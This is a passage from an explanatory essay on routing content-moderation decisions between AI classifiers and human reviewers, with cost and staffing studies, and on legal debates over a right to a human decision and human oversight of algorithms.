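The simplest routing system uses a fixed threshold, for example by sending a person every case in which the model's confidence is below 80%. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) object that a fixed threshold doesn't account for how uncertain the software's estimates are or how the number of posts and available reviewers changes over time. It also doesn't account for a bias in the data, which arises because people review only the posts that the software selects for them.

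With learned deferral, software uses past cases to learn when a person should decide. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small second model to predict whether a language model's moderation decision was right. The second model used the probabilities behind the language model's answer, the confidence it reported, and two special answers it could give, one meaning that the evidence was insufficient and the other that the policy didn't settle the case. This distinction is useful because a senior reviewer may be able to find missing evidence, but only the policy team can fill a gap in the rules.

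On English texts, with GPT-4o-mini as the moderator, the best threshold on a single confidence signal sent 331 of about 900 cases to people, at a total cost of $132. Accepting the model's decision every time cost slightly less, at $127. Learned deferral sent 148 cases to people and cost $38.

The results were weaker on videos in 12 languages. Costs fell from $37 to $22 for GPT-4o-mini but only from $32 to $30 for GPT-4.1-mini, and they did not fall for three open models. The second model also needs labelled examples to learn from, about 3,500 for the texts.

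Most of the researchers work for the company Zefr. Their cost formula assumes that reviewers catch every mistake and never overturn a right decision, and it prices a mistake at only about 1.6 times the cost of a review. They report that the same method came out ahead at other prices, but the dollar savings are a poor guide to cases where a mistake costs thousands of times as much as a review.

Another problem is that a system that keeps learning after launch can learn only from the cases it sends to people, because nobody checks the answers it accepts. After a few lucky results, it could wrongly classify some type of case as safe, stop sending that type to people, and never get the answers that would correct the error. To prevent this, Saketos and colleagues' system treats a confidence level as unreliable until it has enough expert answers at that level. In their tests on the medical questions,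 taking the models' agreement at face value led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of their system. However, they assume that the experts are always right, and they did not test the system on moderation.

Having people review a random sample of accepted decisions would give a platform similar protection. It would also help the platform notice when errors fall unequally on different groups, a risk listed in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026). Without the sample, a system that is confidently wrong about posts in one dialect would rarely send those posts to a person.

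### Hate speech on Twitter

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of what routing could achieve at scale. Native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets drawn from all public tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's policy. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

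Full automation would have worked badly because, at every threshold, the classifiers either missed much of the hate or flagged many harmless tweets. Insults that did not target a protected group were the largest source of false positives, and others came from tweets that quoted hate without endorsing it. GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate, but most of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. It had only a short definition to work from and might have done better with Twitter's full policy, as models did with Bluesky's.

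The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. At the average rate of hateful tweets, 1,000 tweets from that group would contain about 45 hateful ones, compared with three in 1,000 tweets chosen at random.

This is still a hard job for one reviewer. If she catches 60% of the hateful tweets and wrongly removes 3% of the others, she will remove about 27 hateful tweets and 29 harmless ones. Three such reviewers, judging independently and deciding by majority, would remove about 29 hateful tweets and two or three harmless ones.

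The researchers simulated a system with three reviewers per tweet, each reading 100 tweets an hour. The system ranked tweets by hate score and by the likes, replies and shares they received in their first ten minutes. The researchers estimated Twitter's staffing from its 2023 moderator counts, assuming that 31% of the work concerned hate speech.

At that staffing, the system would have prevented an average of 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. The reductions were meaningful in English, French and German, but almost zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Preventing 80% in all eight languages would require about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Using one reviewer per tweet would lower this to 7,200 moderators and 2.6% of revenue, but the simulation does not count the harmless tweets they would remove.

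Ranking by reach saves a lot of money. Finding 80% of hateful tweets would cost 16.6% of revenue, about twice as much as preventing 80% of the engagement with them, because two thirds of hateful tweets received no engagement in the first ten minutes. But ranking by reach would give low priority to a threat that only its target reads.

The simulation is optimistic in several ways. It assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they read and act before it spreads. It also ranks tweets by their early engagement and then counts that same engagement as prevented, although a real moderator would see those numbers only after the engagement had happened. The estimate is sound only if early engagement is a good guide to later exposure. The costs leave out management and training, and the data cover only text from a single day. However, platforms probably use fewer than the simulation's three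 reviewers per tweet.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that online hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. This is convincing for English, where preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets would cost about 1.3% of revenue, and for German, where it would cost about $21 million. It is less convincing for Arabic, which would need at least ten times as many moderators as German for a comparable result, partly because the classifiers perform worse in Arabic. Moderating all eight languages would also cost more than the DSA's maximum fine of 6% of turnover, though EU law would not require a platform to moderate all of those tweets.

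### Queues that outgrow the staff

A review team that is nearly at capacity recovers very slowly from a surge. Suppose it can handle 1,000 cases a day and normally receives 950. If a group that wants to silence someone files 5,000 false reports, the team has room for only 50 of them a day and needs 100 days to clear them all. A team with the same capacity that normally received 800 cases a day would need 25 days.

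Each new case delays the ones behind it, which adds to the cost of a review. If the delay costs €3, *k* rises from €1 to €4. The single reviewer's threshold rises from 7.9% to 17.5% for a €50 case, but only from 4.8% to 4.9% for a €5,000 case. An overloaded platform should therefore cut back on human review of minor cases first and keep sending serious ones to people, which it cannot do with a fixed confidence threshold that ignores the stakes.

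The system tested by Saketos and colleagues sends fewer cases to a person as the queue grows, and when the queue is full, the software's decision stands. That may be acceptable for a minor removal, which the user can contest later. When the decision is whether to close an account that someone depends on, temporarily restricting the account while the case waits would be a safer default, unless the account poses an immediate danger.

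Platforms can make mass reporting less effective by grouping all reports about one post into a single case and not treating the number of reports as evidence of severity. Otherwise, 500 people acting together could push an opponent's harmless post ahead of a real threat that one person reported. Organised groups can also use fake accounts to share a post until its reach qualifies it for urgent review.

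Appeals can overload the review queue too, because a spammer can contest 10,000 removals with little effort. If the removed posts are nearly identical, a reviewer could examine a few and apply the result to the rest. The same method would have helped the users who posted the Colombian cartoon. But a mistake about those few posts can then affect the whole group, so a user should be able to show that her post differs from the others. She may, for example, have quoted the spam to warn people about it.

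## Should people have a right to a human decision?

If a platform removes a user's warning about spam along with the spam itself, she may want her post back and also want a person to read her explanation and take responsibility for the answer. EU law gives her some of this, and legal scholars disagree about whether she should have more. There is a strong case for letting her contest the decision, but a much weaker one for having a person make every decision in the first place, because people would often decide more slowly and no more accurately, with some harm to their own health.

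### Deciding and contesting

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) points out that no decision is purely automated, since people choose the model, select the data and label the examples. Any decision would therefore satisfy a right to "some human involvement". He concludes that the right makes sense only as a claim about what happens after the software classifies a particular person. By that standard, the person who made the hospital video got no human decision.

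In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions. They model this right on due process, the American constitutional principle that the state must follow fair procedures before it takes something important from a person. They want it in addition to rules about how companies design and test their systems.

To contest a decision, people need to know about it, know the reasons for it and have a chance to respond. This doesn't require a human to have made the original decision, and sometimes it doesn't require a human reviewer either. The employee in the hotel contests her login's risk score by entering a code, and she would gain nothing from waiting for an administrator. A platform could also let users test its software, for example by checking whether a post would stay up if the quotation were marked as one. That would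 give an honest user evidence for her appeal, but it would also help spammers get past the filter.

### What can a person offer?

One argument for human decisions is that somebody should have to answer for them. If a platform closes the account that a family's business depends on, the family can't question a classifier about its motives or hold it to a promise. But the company can answer for the classifier, and it can pay damages that a low-paid reviewer usually couldn't. The argument therefore supports clear corporate liability more than human involvement in each decision.

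Another argument for this right is that the affected person is owed reasons and a hearing. Huq's most powerful example counts against his own position. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who had applied for federal housing assistance, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

Huq replies that officials often give no reasons either. The US Supreme Court typically turns down appeals without explanation. He adds that automated decisions do rest on reasons, which the designers supplied in advance. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks software decides arbitrarily, but it wouldn't have helped Taylor. The designers' reasons concerned applicants in general, and she complained that the system had got a fact about her wrong.

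A human reviewer can also make an exception in a case that no one foresaw when writing the rule. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three considerations for judging whether an automated rule respects someone's interest in being an exception: individualization, uncertainty and harm. Roughly, a rule needs more justification if it does not account for a person's particular circumstances, if its prediction about them is uncertain, or if a mistake would seriously harm them. Closing an unusual account that provides someone's income could raise all three concerns.

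Huq's best reply is that many rules exclude exceptions on purpose. A driver doing 70 in a 50 zone can't escape the limit by offering new facts, though those facts could matter if the rule were to "drive reasonably." Even with an open instruction like that, officials tend to develop narrower rules after applying it thousands of times, which leaves little for a later reviewer to add.

Platforms have both kinds of rules. A ban on copies of a known abuse image leaves almost nothing to argue about, but people can disagree about what a ban on praising violence covers, as in the case of the newspaper that quoted the gunman's admirer. New slang and new conflicts also keep producing cases that nobody has considered.

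Huq accepts that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component, which would exclude them from much of content moderation. He was writing about software that predicts outcomes from past data, before language models could apply a written standard and generate reasons for the result. He also limited his argument to decisions by the state, such as those on welfare and bail. So it is unclear how he would divide a platform's work between people and software today.

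Solove and Matsumi (2024) object more broadly to replacing people, arguing that automated systems favour whatever can be counted and that leaving out the rest changes the nature of the decision. But they also say that people often review an algorithm's output badly. If both points are right, they support having a person decide some cases from scratch, but give little support to the cheaper arrangement in which a person signs off what the software proposes.

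### Judging someone by the group she resembles

Some people object to automated decisions because they want to be judged on what they did. Huq uses an example from philosophy to work out what is right about this objection. Suppose his laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen 90% of the time. He is out of the room and guesses that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Both have good grounds for their belief, but only the friend would have believed something different if the screen had been red.

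A platform might ban an account because it is new, foreign and active at night, like most spam accounts, or because it sent 4,000 identical messages. The first kind of ban may be right nine times in ten, but it gives an honest user no way to stay out of trouble. It is also a poor deterrent, because nothing the user does would change the result.

This is a good reason to demand evidence about conduct but, as Huq notes, not to require a human decision, because software can also examine conduct, for example by counting identical messages, and people can also judge by resemblance.

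### A better machine instead

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". His term is broader than the statistical calibration discussed in the previous section. The system must not rely on flawed training data, and it must meet its industry's common standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves most of the detail to later work.

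His main argument is that reviewers may undo good decisions as well as bad ones, and that the people who appeal may not be those with the best cases. He imagines that for every Catherine Taylor there is an "Elizabeth Taylor" whom the system rightly turned down and who is willing to lie. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* makes the same point with the example of wealthy parents who contest grades their children deserved.

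Suppose a platform bans 10,000 accounts, 500 of them wrongly. A fifth of the wrongly banned users appeal, and so do a tenth of the others. The reviewer restores 60% of the accounts that deserve it but also believes one in ten of the false stories:

| | Wrongly banned | Rightly banned |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 500 | 9,500 |
| Appeals | 100 | 950 |
| Restored | 60 | 95 |

Appeals fix 60 mistakes but create 95, so the number of wrong outcomes rises from 500 to 535 and Huq's worry is real. But if a wrongful ban does ten times as much harm as a restored spam account, total harm falls by about 10%. Huq is right that wrongly restoring an account does some harm, but on most platforms it probably does far less than leaving a wrongful ban in place, except where the restored account belongs to someone dangerous.

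He also points to American sentencing. After the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. The comparison is suggestive, but a difference between two judges doesn't prove that either made a mistake.

In a case like Taylor's, Huq thinks the question is whether the system that classified her was flawed, not whether it made an error about her. If it was flawed, the agency should repair it for everyone. The Colombian police cartoon case supports his view, since the successful appeals left the faulty entry in place. But those appeals did restore the users' posts. The promise of a better classifier next year isn't enough for a user who has lost her account, and she can't find out whether the current one is well calibrated. Meeting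 "industry standards" would also be a weak requirement, because the industry has no agreed way to measure accuracy.

### Speed, privacy and harm to moderators

Software can remove an intimate image or lock a stolen account within seconds. It also treats identical posts identically.

An automated decision may sometimes be kinder as well. Huq argues that a hurried official who dislikes you can be more humiliating than a machine, and suggests that people who face stigma for claiming welfare might prefer an automated interface. Human review also means that a stranger sees the user's private material. At Google, staff looked at a sick child's photographs, and a chatbot company's reviewers have to read private conversations.

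Human review may also harm the reviewers. EFF says the main benefit of automation is sparing moderators from horrific material, which they often view for little pay and with devastating effects on their mental health. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had traumatised them. EFF adds that people who label such material to train the software face a similar problem, so automation shifts some of the harm to them.

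The amount of harm to moderators depends on when the law requires human review. Under a right to a human first decision, moderators would have to look at all of the roughly 6 million posts flagged in the first section's worked example. If they heard only appeals, and users contested 1% of the removals, they would look at about 60,000. Those 60,000 might include some of the most upsetting posts, but the smaller number is still a strong reason to have the right apply only after the automated decision. Harm to moderators is not a sufficient argument against human review, though, because companies can also reduce it by shortening shifts, blurring images and paying for treatment.

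### Green's case against requiring oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, policies and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise that a person keeps the discretion to disagree, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green thinks all three approaches have the same two flaws.

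The first problem is that people can't do what the policies ask of them. An agency can avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything, and a right to ask for a human afterwards helps only those who know about it and use it. Giving people discretion to override the system doesn't reliably help either. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often made the opposite mistake, overriding recommendations to release defendants, and have tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

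Green finds that the word "meaningful" implies that the reviewer must be able to override the system, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information. He argues that people with the power to override mostly use it badly, that explanations can increase their trust in wrong answers, and that training does not eliminate automation bias.

He also cites some counterevidence, a study of child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Most of his examples concern people who check a prediction, which is a different task from hearing someone who brings a new fact. The first flaw he identifies is therefore a stronger argument against routine approval than against appeals.

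The second flaw is that the requirement makes bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score may not change any sentence, judges have no reason to use it, and if it may, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

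He also argues that some systems are unjust even when they are accurate, which better reviewers could not fix, and that careful oversight would make it harder to argue that an agency should give them up. Someone who objects to the police scanning every face in a crowd will still object if an attentive officer checks the matches.

### What Green would do instead

Under Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, an agency has to justify an algorithm before using it. It first asks whether the use is so objectionable that no safeguard could make it acceptable. If not, it considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted:

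| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm not trustworthy | Mostly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps | Only people |
| Algorithm trustworthy | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps |

If the plan includes human oversight, the agency must show by experiment that the oversight works, ideally testing it with laypeople first and then with the staff who will do the job, and must keep monitoring it afterwards. The agency then publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides. Green models this process on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

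Huq and Green are closer than their papers' titles suggest. On a platform, duplicate spam would fall in the bottom left of the table and the teenager's rap lyric on the right, and Huq would probably agree with both placements. Green accepts, citing Huq, that a general right to a human decision may be a bad idea, but adds that decisions involving ethics and context still need human judgment.

Green's proposal fits public agencies better than companies. Meta doesn't answer to an elected body such as a city council, and it updates its classifiers too often for one to vote on each change. A regulator could approve a type of use, such as automatic bans for fraud, and leave individual updates to the company. Public approval is also a limited safeguard, because a majority may approve a system that mostly hurts other people.

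Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, agrees with Green about the problem but would keep human reviewers and redesign their job. In his research, systems that gave direct answers made people rely on them more over time, and those people later missed even obvious errors. He therefore wants agencies to test whether staff can still spot a failure after months of using a system that is usually right. This proposal is more modest than Green's, and a platform could adopt it without new legislation.

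### The person who takes the blame

Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who had used it. The chief called the investigation sloppy and said the technology had not failed. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher whose work Green cites, calls the position those officers were in a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who chose it. The officers did make a mistake, and the department disciplined two of them, but they had not decided to buy a system that was nearly always wrong.

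A moderator who approves 600 removals in a shift could easily end up in the same position. This weakens the idea that a human decision makes someone answerable, because that person often has the least control. A company can reduce the danger by recording who set the threshold, who decided how many seconds each case gets, and who had the authority to change either.

It would also help to say what the human is there to do. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several roles for a human in the loop, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected, carrying responsibility, and slowing the system down.

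A human reviewer's job depends on the role she is meant to serve. A reviewer who is supposed to correct errors needs evidence and time, and it makes sense to judge her by her accuracy. One who is there to give banned users a hearing has to listen and reply, even when the ban was right. If her role is to slow the system down, it may be enough that she can sign only 50 bans a day. Huq sees some merit in this last role for armed drones, because requiring a person might limit the number of strikes. When a company promises only "human review", users can assume it means whichever role they prefer.

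### Judging cases or judging the system

Huq calls the review of single cases "retail" and thinks an agency's scarce time is usually better spent testing the whole system. Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, makes a similar argument about platforms. She argues that they decide too many posts for any court-like body to supervise, so regulators should look at how a company designs and runs its moderation and put less weight on whether it got a particular post right.

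This argument is convincing about where regulators should look first, since an audit also covers users who never appealed. But an audit doesn't restore anybody's account, and it will rarely uncover facts that only the user knows. Kaminski and Urban propose having both audits and appeals, which works best if successful appeals also lead the platform to fix the rule or label that caused the error.

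York and McSherry (2026), writing for EFF in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, want companies to disclose when and how they use automation, to audit their systems regularly for bias, especially in languages with little training data, and to hold outside vendors to the same standards. They also want users to be able to appeal and add context, and human moderators to decide those appeals promptly.

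EFF also wants software to help moderators without replacing them, which goes further than a right to appeal. But it endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards that allow automated removals and suspensions, with or without human review, if there is enough confidence in their quality. The principles look more workable than EFF's demand, because a platform that automatically removes millions of copied spam messages is replacing moderators, and few users would want it to stop.

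### Does human review seem fairer?

Green cites experiments in which participants found decisions by algorithms less fair and less trustworthy than decisions by people, and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. In one of these, by Min Kyung Lee, people thought an algorithm and a manager were equally fair when the work was mechanical, such as scheduling, but thought the algorithm was less fair when the work seemed to need human judgment, such as hiring. If this carries over to moderation, users would mind an automated spam filter much less than an automated ruling on a joke.

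Offering an appeal doesn't necessarily make a decision seem fairer. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios ran a large online experiment on social media users whose accounts had supposedly broken the rules. None of the appeal processes they tested made the decision seem fairer than having no appeal. Participants objected to the decision, but many also objected to automation, inconsistent enforcement or moderation itself, which an appeal form doesn't address.

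Research on the police and courts is somewhat more encouraging. Huq describes work by the psychologist Tom Tyler that links a fair hearing to greater willingness to obey the law afterwards, but notes that other researchers have recently challenged the evidence. Platforms might see a similar effect if users believed that somebody had listened, or they might see none, because a form letter from a company is a poor substitute for a hearing before a judge.

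Feeling fairly treated is also different from being treated fairly. A friendly reviewer who upholds every ban might satisfy more people than a program that gives curt replies but corrects half the mistakes. Preferences may change too. Huq suspects that children who grow up with machines may come to see today's wish for a human as a matter of taste. That is possible, though people who have lost 20 years of photographs may still want to talk to a person.

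### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

| Question | Fact or value? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Do reviewers fix more mistakes than they add? | Fact | Cases with known answers, planted in the real queue |
| Do people with good cases appeal more often? | Fact | A random audit of contested and uncontested decisions |
| Does a human answer make losing easier to accept? | Fact | The same decision and reasons, randomly presented as coming from a person or from software |
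| How many wrongful bans are worth one dangerous account caught? | Value | A public choice that someone has to defend |
| Is a hearing owed even if hearings add errors? | Value | Argument about what respect requires |
| May users give up human review in exchange for speed? | Value | Argument about which rights people may trade |

Many arguments for human decisions mix claims about accuracy with claims about what people are owed. Someone who says that software can't understand context is making a factual claim, and a better model could prove her wrong. If she would still want a person to decide, her real reason was something else. Suppose tests showed that software got 2% of appeals wrong and people got 4% wrong. Huq would presumably choose the software. Someone who thinks that a banned user is owed a hearing could rationally accept the extra mistakes, as long as she admits that they will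 harm other users.

A platform could respect both views by letting each user choose between an instant AI decision and a slower human one. But a shop owner losing money every day might choose the AI because she can't afford to wait. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) objects to this sort of bargain, holding that vulnerable people should not face pressure to give up basic rights, even if someone calculates that doing so would leave them better off. Platforms that offer the choice could reduce that pressure by restoring the account with limited features while the human appeal is pending.
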